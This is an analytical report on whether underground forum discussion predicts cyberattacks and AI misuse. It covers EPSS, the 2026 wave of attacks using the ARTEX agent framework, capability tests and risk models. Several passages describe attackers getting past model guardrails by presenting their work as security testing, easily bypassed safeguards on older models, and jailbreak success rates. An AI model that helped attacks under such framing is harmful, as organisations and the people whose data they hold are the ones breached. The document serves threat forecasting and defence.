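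The table cannot show how much the underground sites added, because the three sources overlap. Suppose 1,000 flaws have public exploit code, attackers use 90 of them, and forum members mention 200 of them. If members are only passing on links to the public code, attackers should use about 18 of those 200, the same 9% as for all 1,000. If attackers use 50 of the 200, a forum mention adds information beyond the existence of public code. The likelihood ratio for a forum mention across all flaws could be the same in both cases.

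Who was talking also mattered. Flaws discussed on Russian-language sites were 19 times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw, though this is based on few cases. When Almukaynizi added data on who wrote the posts and how those people were connected to other members, recall rose by more than 19% with no loss of precision. Exploit sales also seem to be informative. Bullough and colleagues cite research by Allodi and Massacci, who found that an exploit's sale on a criminal market was a much better sign of attacks than the severity score.

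### A good signal with mostly false alarms

*Patch Before Exploited* reports that a model combining underground mentions with public sources caught 90% of the flaws that attackers used and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest. Attackers used very few of the flaws overall, so many of the model's warnings were probably false alarms.

Applied to the 12,598 flaws in Almukaynizi's study, the rates give these results:

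- The model catches 275 of the 306 flaws that attackers used.
- It also flags 1,598 of the 12,292 flaws that they did not.
- Of its 1,873 alarms, 15% are right and 85% are false.

An alarm is about 7 times as likely for a flaw that attackers use as for one they don't (90% versus 13%), however common attacks are. But the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how many flaws attackers use. It would be 63% if they used 20% of flaws, and only 3% if they used 0.5%.

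A company deciding what to repair might still find this model useful. By repairing 15% of the flaws, it would fix 90% of the dangerous ones, and each false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary repair. The same alarms would be a poor basis for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### Predicting attacks on particular companies

IARPA's CAUSE programme had the harder goal of forecasting attacks on specific organisations. IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* explains that victims usually detect an attack in its late stages, but that scouting and planning may leave traces earlier. In the presentation *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Program Overview*, Rahmer gave the target as warnings "hours to weeks earlier" than existing methods could manage.

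One IARPA-funded team built a system that searched dark-web posts and tweets by security experts for words that signal a new threat (Sapienza and Bessi, 2017, *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions*). The system issued 661 alerts between September 2016 and January 2017, and about 84% were relevant to "current or imminent" threats. A later version, described in *DISCOVER* (Sapienza, Ernala and colleagues, 2018), also searched security blogs and identified terms related to emerging threats with over 80% precision.

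These figures are much higher than the 15% in the example above, largely because the standard is easier to meet. An alert can be relevant to a threat even if no attack follows, and a "current" threat is already present. Precision also doesn't measure how many threats the system missed. The 2017 paper's evidence of lead time is a single case chosen after the event. The paper argues that the method could have helped organisations prepare for Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that caused widespread disruption in October 2016.

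Deb, Lerman and Ferrara ran a much stricter test in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (2018). They collected 432,060 English posts from 113 forums and used three programs to score how positive or negative each post was. Two defence companies supplied records of malicious software on their computers, staff visits to malicious websites, and malicious emails. The researchers looked for forums whose mood changed up to 30 days before attacks, then forecast attacks for each month from July 2017 to January 2018. They counted a warning as correct if it came within a day or two of an attack.

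Two companies, three kinds of attack and seven months gave 42 comparisons between models. A model using forum sentiment had the best F1 score in 15 of them. Two simple models based on how often the company had been attacked before, which a company can easily get from its own log, had the best score in 23 between them.

Even the 15 wins probably overstate how well the forums predicted attacks. For each kind of attack at each company, the team could compare 113 forums, three scoring programs and 31 time lags, and some of those more than 10,000 combinations would match the attacks by luck. For malicious software at the first company, a different forum scored best in July, September and November, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust. The link between mood and attacks was also inconsistent, since malicious emails at the second company increased after a positive mood on one forum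 and a negative mood on another.

One forum signal also shows the effect of the base rate. In November, the first company found malicious software 27 times, and the signal gave 42 warnings, with 60% precision and 93% recall. In January, there was only one such event, and the same signal gave 61 warnings, one correct and 60 false.

The sentiment forecasts for malicious emails at that company got worse towards the end of the year. Deb and colleagues thought this was because some important forums had gone offline, a risk for any system that depends on a few sources.

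Other studies reported larger gains. Almukaynizi looked for rules linking underground activity to later attacks on two companies, and raised the F1 score by more than 45% on average over a baseline. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal and colleagues, 2018) also reported a significant improvement from its best web signals. But a forecast can improve by a large percentage and still be weak. For example, an F1 score of 0.20 that rises by 45% is still only 0.29.

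### What defenders use now

The most successful system to come out of this research is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which security teams use to decide which flaws to fix first. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which used 16 variables and worked in a spreadsheet. It estimated the chance that attackers would use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The current version estimates the chance that each flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days, and is updated daily.

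The developers improved EPSS mainly by adding data and using better machine learning. The third version had 1,477 variables (*SecScore*, 2024), and they trained it on 6.4 million observed attempts to exploit flaws (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists EPSS's main types of data as flaw descriptions, references, signs of exploit code, and attacks recorded by sensors and decoy computers.

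Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the fourth version of EPSS, from 2025, with a rule of repairing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more. The rule flags about half of all flaws, including 74.6% of those that attackers use in the next 30 days, but only 6% of the flaws it flags are attacked. EPSS catches roughly the same share of attacked flaws by flagging 6% of all flaws, and 47% of the flaws it flags are attacked.

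The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633 for ranking dangerous flaws above harmless ones, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. It now covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells support for it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the data and model are not public. However, the daily scores are public, so outsiders can compare them with later attacks.

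EPSS does use online talk, and its fourth version added hundreds of websites and feeds that discuss flaws. But underground forums do not appear among the announced additions, and the improvement Empirical Security highlights in the fifth version's data is better recognition of published exploit code. This shows that a forecaster can do very well without making forums central. Forums may still be useful, since the expense and legal awkwardness of collecting them are also reasons to leave them out.

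EPSS has an easier task than an early-warning system in one respect. Attackers often keep using a flaw for years, so a forecast that last month's attacks will continue is often right. Cyentia found that 38% of current attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. Predicting the first attack on a flaw is harder, and forum posts would be most valuable for that. There may be time for them to help, since half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are not attacked until at least 139 days after publication.

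### What carries over to AI misuse

The methods used to study cyberattack prediction carry over to AI misuse better than the numerical results do. Anyone who claims that forum posts predict AI misuse should test the claim on events that came after the prediction rule was written, and compare it with the simplest alternative forecast. For software flaws, that forecast uses published exploit code or a log of past attacks. For AI misuse, it might use the release of a model that can do the task. A forum signal is worth the effort only if it improves on such a forecast.

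The figures for software flaws don't carry over to criminal adoption of AI, because it has no CVE number. Two people who mention the same CVE number are discussing the same flaw, but it is unclear whether cloning a relative's voice for fraud and selling automated phone agents count as one new method or two. An analyst who defines the categories after the fact can make almost any signal look successful. Even for software flaws, the records are becoming less complete. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a forecast that many small flaws in software that AI writes on demand will never get a CVE number.

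Lead time is also harder to define for criminal uses of AI than for flaws. For a flaw, the count starts when the database publishes it. For a criminal use of AI, the count could start with a model's release, the first forum post or the first tutorial, and each choice gives a different lead time.

The outcome is the hardest part to record because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. When an outcome goes unrecorded, a correct warning can look false. Sabottke and colleagues had this problem on a small scale. Symantec had no product for Linux, so a correct prediction about a Linux flaw could count as a false alarm. The program's results improved when they restricted the test to Microsoft and Adobe products, which Symantec covered well.

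The relationship between talk and attacks also changes over time. An earlier study predicted exploit code with 87.5% precision using flaws from 1991 to 2007, but Sabottke and colleagues could not match that on flaws from 2014. Dumitraș (2015) attributes this to people publishing exploit code in more scattered places and to a smaller share of flaws coming under attack. The third version of EPSS also lost a little accuracy over two years. AI tools change faster, so a rule based on 2023 chatbots may already be out of date.

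Warnings can also change the outcome. Bullough and colleagues point out that attackers may move to other targets once they know what defenders expect. Similarly, if an AI company reads about a jailbreak and blocks it, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

Finally, there are very few past waves of AI misuse to learn from. The Twitter study included 77 exploited flaws. If a signal had appeared before attacks on 62 of them, its recall would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 89%. If a signal had appeared before four of five waves of AI misuse, its recall would be 80%, but the interval would run from 28% to over 99%. The signal might miss most such waves or almost none of them, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 adds only one more case.

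## Did the forums give warning of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026?

In autumn 2026, British and American agencies warned that attackers were increasingly using AI agents to break into organisations. Hughes and colleagues had finished collecting their forum data in July, so they could not have adjusted their conclusions to fit what followed. The autumn is therefore a fair test of whether the forums gave warning, although it is only one case.

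### What happened

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses exploited faster*, a blog post describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC connected the attacks with agentic offensive frameworks, chiefly one called ARTEX. The weaknesses were not new, but attackers could now exploit them quickly, persistently and cheaply. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that attackers tried all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession, with effects ranging from outages to break-ins.

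One of the first campaigns to become public hit South Korean financial companies. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the break-ins to late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike revealed the campaign on 7 October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the hacker used both ARTEX and Claude. The attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (Hale, 2026). The FBI also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that made more than 2,250 further customer accounts accessible. In some cases attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

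The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. POLITICO identified it as ARTEX. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of that disruption. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

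CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that combined the same software with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack high-value targets.

The FBI's first notice, on 13 November, covered only ARTEX, which the FBI said had been abused since at least August. A second, on 5 December, covered agentic frameworks in general. The FBI said in it that campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, had been under way since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

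### How much of the rise did anyone measure?

Most of the evidence for a rise comes from the impressions of people who investigate attacks. Neither Martin nor Johnson reports a number behind the NCSC's "marked rise", and the FBI's December notice gave no count of incidents. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents.

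These people see many more attacks than outsiders do, and their accounts agree. But publicity probably explains part of what they noticed. After CrowdStrike described ARTEX in October, investigators could recognise it in attacks they might have treated as ordinary hacking in August.

Japan has the clearest measured increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. However, the regulator counted all such breaches, whether or not they involved AI, and the belief that many did is also an impression. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

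Some of the disruption that autumn had causes other than AI-assisted attacks. Skinner reports that officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread outages at American agencies and on Microsoft platforms. Johnson adds that some outages seemed to result from the rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

### What ARTEX is and how it spread

ARTEX is free software for security testing. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing website GitHub in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) outlines how it works. The user names a target and a goal and has little to do after that. One AI agent divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with existing security tools and record what they find.

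ARTEX has no language model of its own, so each user connects one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, which showed no obvious guardrails when users described their work as security testing.

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report on South Korea, the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer's statement that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". Other people already had copies, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, users had copied it into their own accounts more than 6,900 times.

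The best figures on ARTEX's spread come from the security company Intezer. Each ARTEX user runs a control page, called a console, and many leave theirs visible on the internet. Every console displays the same small icon, so Intezer could find them in records of internet scans from 1 June to 24 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives the total as 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October.

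Many consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of consoles is not the number of attacks. Intezer also counted a console again whenever it moved to a new internet address, and missed consoles behind firewalls. Half of the visible consoles stayed up for eight days or less, so the total over months is much larger than the number running at once, which was about 4,200 in the last week. This may partly explain why other reports give smaller figures. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gave just over 1,400 on 9 November, and the FBI cited more than 1,600.

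Removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop it, but the growth had already begun. Subtracting the later consoles leaves 831 that appeared before 8 October. If no more appeared in July than in August, at least 740 of these must have appeared after 1 September, or more than 130 a week. That is more than ten times the August rate, and the original was still on GitHub at the time. CrowdStrike's report came out just before the removal, so publicity may explain much of the growth that followed.

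Another developer, ThreatBook, withdrew the open-source version of its CyberStrikeAI framework in November after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026).

### HexStrike, a year earlier

Forum members had discussed a similar tool, HexStrike AI, in 2025. It is also a free framework for security testers, and it works with AI programs that people already use, such as Claude Code. In early September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that members of dark-web forums had begun discussing HexStrike AI within hours of its release. They wanted to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used networking product. Some said they had succeeded, and some offered to sell access to vulnerable systems.

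This is the strongest example of a forum warning about the attacks of 2026. The members had identified the right method, which was to connect free software built for defenders to a language model and use it to attack systems whose owners had not yet installed a fix. They only claimed to have succeeded, but they also offered access for sale, which takes more commitment than talk.

Anyone who read the HexStrike posts and predicted a wave of such attacks in autumn 2025 would have been wrong, at least on the public evidence. The rise came a year later, with a different tool. The posts were useful to a company deciding whether to speed up its repairs over the next two years, but they were a false alarm for one deciding whether to put extra staff on duty in October 2025.

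### Signals from outside the forums

In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The forecast, which came from a government assessment rather than a forum, was very close to what happened.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker's server that investigators found open to the internet in April 2026. The attacker had used Claude Code and the AI agent OpenClaw to help run an operation that scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and exploited it more than 900 times. The server also held stolen data that the attacker had sorted and checked.

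Around the same time, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws. The Record quoted him as warning that AI was making large-scale exploitation more likely when used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The autumn's attackers, however, mostly exploited old weaknesses, and the FBI thought ARTEX let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks.

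### The signals side by side

The table compares the main signals from before September 2026 by mechanism, actors and timing. The attacks came in the second half of 2026 and used freely available agent software against known weaknesses. According to Cisco Talos, the attackers were mainly criminals seeking money and groups linked to China.

| Date | Signal | Origin | Mechanism | Actors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
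| 2025 | NCSC forecast | Government | Mostly: AI tools and known flaws | No | Roughly: by 2027 |
| September 2025 | HexStrike discussions | Forums | Yes | Only forum criminals | No |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's espionage report | Platform records | Partly: agents, but privately built software | Partly: Chinese state hackers | No |
| April 2026 | The DFIR Report | Attacker's server | Mostly: general AI agents and a known flaw | One opportunistic attacker | No |
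| About May 2026 | "Patch wave" warning | Government | Partly: newly found flaws | Skilled users | Soon, without a date |
| May 2026 | Google's criminal zero-day | Company research | No: a new flaw | Partly: prominent criminal groups | No |
| June 2026 | Halcyon's report of a surge in AI crime tools | Dark web | Partly: tools in general | Criminals in general | No |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes alert | Governments | Only in general terms | No | Yes: within months |
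| To 10 July 2026 | Cambridge data | Open forums | Partly: everyday agents and a trade in model access | Ordinary forum members | No |
| July 2026 | ARTEX on GitHub | Code repository | Yes | No | No |
| August 2026 | Flashpoint's midyear count | Forums and chat channels | Partly: AI toolkits and local models | Criminals in general | No |

None of these signals identified all three. Only the alert from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, got the timing right. It said AI would transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." A warning that broad can easily come true, and it gave organisations little idea which attacks to expect.

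The Halcyon and Flashpoint reports got the direction right. But Flashpoint had already reported a surge for December 2025. If a firm reports a surge every few months, one of its reports will eventually come just before a real rise. To show that the August count gave warning of the autumn rise, Flashpoint would need earlier counts, made the same way, that stayed low when no rise followed.

No forum post about ARTEX from before September seems to have become public. The FBI, Cisco Talos and Intezer all trace ARTEX's early spread to GitHub. A threat intelligence firm may hold a pre-September post in a private collection. Chinese-language chat groups are an obvious place to look, because Intezer could read the interface language on many consoles and 80% of those were in Chinese. The Cambridge study's English search terms would have been poorly suited to finding discussions in those groups.

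### Were the forum researchers wrong?

Hughes and colleagues could hardly have seen ARTEX, because their data ended in the month it was released. They described ordinary members of open forums, and nothing that happened in the autumn shows that their description was inaccurate.

The view that criminals adapt other people's technology also held up well. In autumn 2026, criminals used a security developer's software and technology companies' models, and exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The NCSC said the tools that the agents used "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to."

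The researchers were less accurate about speed. Hughes and colleagues thought criminal innovations took a long time to mature, but attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. The developer had already made the software easy to use, so criminals could skip the slow stage in which specialists turn an awkward tool into a service.

A lack of forum discussion was also particularly weak evidence that criminals were not using ARTEX. It was free, worked with ordinary models and took plain-language instructions, so criminals had little to sell or teach one another.

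Their advice not to panic is harder to judge. Someone who postponed repairs because of it would have suffered. But the NCSC's advice in November was also fairly calm. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

### Was the better warning in code repositories?

GitHub revealed more about ARTEX than the forums did. Anyone could see in July that the software existed and what it was for. But many similar projects were also public. The NCSC named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon as well as ARTEX, and HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI and Hephaestus bring the total to nine. Attackers have abused several of these, and ARTEX became the predominant one. Someone who predicted that outcome for each framework on its release would have been right one time in nine. The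 real rate is lower, since the list leaves out frameworks that nobody noticed.

ARTEX's popularity on GitHub would have given only a little warning. The FBI estimated that the project gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, in its first ten weeks. Counting from any date in July, those ten weeks ended in September or early October, when attacks were already under way. Defenders, students and curious programmers also star projects, so the total doesn't show how many attackers were interested.

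Regular scans for consoles would have been more useful. In August they would have found almost nothing, although the first attacks had begun. By late September they would have shown rapid growth, a few weeks before the European Commission detected the attack on it and well before the first FBI notice. They would not have protected the earliest victims, but other organisations could have used them to learn which software to prepare for. Scans are also easy to repeat in the same way each week, unlike a search for AI talk across forums in several languages.

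Access reselling is a less convincing early signal. The NCSC said that attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But forum members had been trading access since 2023 without such a rise, so the trade alone could not show that one would begin in September 2026. A sudden change in the trade, such as a surge in orders from customers running agents, might have given warning, but nobody has published figures showing one. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek also suggests that many attackers had little need for stolen accounts.

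The release of cheap models that could run these frameworks may therefore have been a better warning sign than the resale of expensive ones. Loui told the conference that attackers were using older models whose guardrails were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent very simple instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. Part of the difference came from the software around the model, so anyone tracking only models or only frameworks would have missed how well the two worked together.

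### What someone could have known in August

The HexStrike posts, the exposed server and the arrival of ARTEX are easy to pick out now that we know what they led to. In August they appeared alongside evidence that pointed to other conclusions. Forum members were still complaining that AI had not made them richer. Google's zero-day and the "patch wave" warning drew attention to newly discovered flaws. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which suggested the danger would come from the most capable models, but the autumn's attackers often needed only cheap ones.

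A careful reader of this evidence could reasonably have expected AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses to increase within a year or two, but could only have guessed that the increase would come in September.

Even the NCSC did not announce the rise while it was beginning. In the annual review it launched on 3 November, the agency said it expected AI to increase attackers' "speed, scale and efficiency" (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September. These accounts may be compatible, because the attackers were mostly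 using old flaws and the agency may have written its review some weeks before publishing it.

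## Could these signals improve forecasts of misuse of the most capable models?

Forum data could be worth collecting if it made forecasts of misuse slightly more accurate, even if it cannot show in which month attacks will rise. Whether it would improve forecasts depends on what information forecasters already have, most of which comes from testing the models.

### Capability tests and uplift studies

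A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its most demanding hacking tests on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. An older range, The Last Ones, has a 32-step attack route planted by the testers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route. It also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which AISI says no model could complete before April 2025.

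AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, typically in 42.6 hours at a cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

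AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range also had no security staff to notice an intruder, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this range required. The test is strong evidence of what the models can do and how little it costs, but it provides no evidence of how many people will try.

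Even capability, which testers can measure directly, has been hard to forecast. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it on its first use. Thesis9 adds that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. Forum data could not have corrected those forecasts, because criminals did not help develop the models.

Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, come closer to misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that such studies are expensive, limited to models that already exist, and sometimes impossible. Nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for an experiment, for example. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests now need defenders who can detect and counter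 an attack. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had done, so a break-in that isn't fully cleaned up may make the next one cheaper than tests suggest.

### Expert judgement and risk models

Governments also ask analysts for their judgement. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses the threat up to 2028, and the agency says such assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds the judgement that attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known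 flaws in old technology at scale.

On the scale that British intelligence analysts share, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%. Even with these ranges, the forecasts will be hard to score in 2028 unless someone defines "AI-powered" malware and "routine" use beforehand. The NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years is also hard to score, because no one can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI.

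Quantitative risk models are meant to show the reasoning behind such a judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two main approaches. One breaks a scenario into parts and estimates each, while the other uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. Murray, of the non-profit SaferAI, and colleagues used the first approach to build nine models of cybercrime, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

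For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The starting values are for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, and come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Experts then estimated how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. A simulation repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

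The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and those nine covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts. The AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to sparse data, since criminals do not report how many of them there are or how often they attempt attacks. Forum data might help fill this gap, and one of the co-authors works at Flare, which collects it.

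### Do company thresholds use threat intelligence?

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on how many criminals want such a model or what they would pay for access.

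Murray and colleagues write that AI companies typically add safeguards when a test result crosses a threshold. They object that nobody has measured the risk itself, so a company cannot show how much its safeguards reduce it.

There are still good reasons to keep forum data out of these thresholds. A company has to set safeguards before it releases a model, but most criminals can reveal what they want from the model only after its release. A company that sees little forum activity could also be tempted to relax safeguards against people who never post.

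Threat intelligence is more clearly useful once a model has been released. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and forum or Telegram posts have already helped the company identify some criminal users. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a criminal made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. But real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account after the second attempt. Forum posts showing how long jailbreaks keep working would be a useful check on the laboratory figure.

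### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows which parts of a forecast the forums could improve:

Expected annual harm = actors × share adopting × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues leave out the share adopting because they assume attackers have full access to AI. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the formula above, the share adopting covers both whether people can get a suitable model and whether they choose to use it.

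| Term | What capability tests show | What forum data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Almost nothing | Whether newcomers are arriving, but not the total |
| Share adopting | Whether a model is good enough to be worth using, and how often it refuses | Which models people use, what access costs and how long jailbreaks last |
| Attempts each | How long a run takes and what it costs | Bottlenecks between attempts, such as getting accounts or laundering money |
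| Chance of success | The success rate against a chosen target | Complaints and independent reports of success, both unrepresentative |
| Damage per success | Almost nothing | A few hints, such as the price of stolen data |

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of 10,000 people who break into small companies adopt a new AI system. If these 500 adopters each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 a year. If each successful attack does $50,000 of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

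The system caused only part of this harm, because the same people would have attacked companies anyway. Suppose that without AI each would have made eight attempts with a 1% chance of success. That gives 40 successful attacks and $2 million of damage, so AI adds $8 million.

In practice, forecasters would know the share adopting and the chance of success only within wide ranges. The next table keeps the other figures fixed and shows how much it would help to have better information about each.

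| Invented case | Share adopting | Chance of success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor information about both | 1–25% | 1–4% | $1m–$100m |
| Better capability tests | 1–25% | 2–3% | $2m–$75m |
| Better forum data | 3–10% | 1–4% | $3m–$40m |
| Both | 3–10% | 2–3% | $6m–$30m |

With better tests alone, the highest estimate is still about 38 times the lowest. Forum data alone reduces the ratio more, to about 13, because adoption was the more uncertain term. With both, the highest estimate is five times the lowest.

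The example assumes that forum data can narrow the estimate of adoption that much. The data is probably better at showing changes in adoption than its level, because nobody knows the total number of offenders or how closely forum members resemble the rest. The terms also affect one another. Late adopters may be less skilled than early ones, which would lower the average chance of success, and an easy tool may attract people who were not criminals before.

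### The case for using forum data

Forum posts are evidence of demand because the people who might misuse a model decide what to ask of it. Members prefer ordinary coding help and cheap accounts. No test of a model would reveal that preference. In a cyber range test, for example, the testers choose the model and the target.

Forums also show how difficult a model is to use in practice. Hughes and colleagues point out that legitimate start-ups often spend heavily on fitting AI to their own work, and that software innovations can take a long time to adapt to local needs. Criminals probably face similar expenses and delays. A forecaster who assumes that misuse begins when a model is released will therefore often be too early, and forum complaints about what still does not work can help correct the estimate.

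Such complaints could test an assumption in the SaferAI study, which used a language model to simulate experts. The resulting estimates were that late-2025 AI would slightly reduce expected losses from ransomware against large companies, partly because unreliable tools would mislead the attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the way the model set its ranges also contributed to the estimated reduction. Posts from people who had tried AI in ransomware attacks would be better evidence than the model's guess.

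The same simulated experts often expected risk to jump once AI got past a narrow bottleneck. Tutorials and requests for help can reveal where such bottlenecks are. Hughes and colleagues note that people often copy an early success into other fields before exploring the alternatives, so forums can show a solution spreading. For example, a voice system that works in bank fraud is likely to turn up in other frauds.

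### The case against

Forum members mostly discuss models they can get. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI had not yet released it, so forum members could not have described using it. Forums provide evidence about earlier models, and a forecast of what the newest ones will make possible has to start from tests.

Some of the most dangerous users will not appear on forums. Hostile states and skilled criminal groups have little reason to ask there which chatbot to use. According to RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive attributes 75% of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states.

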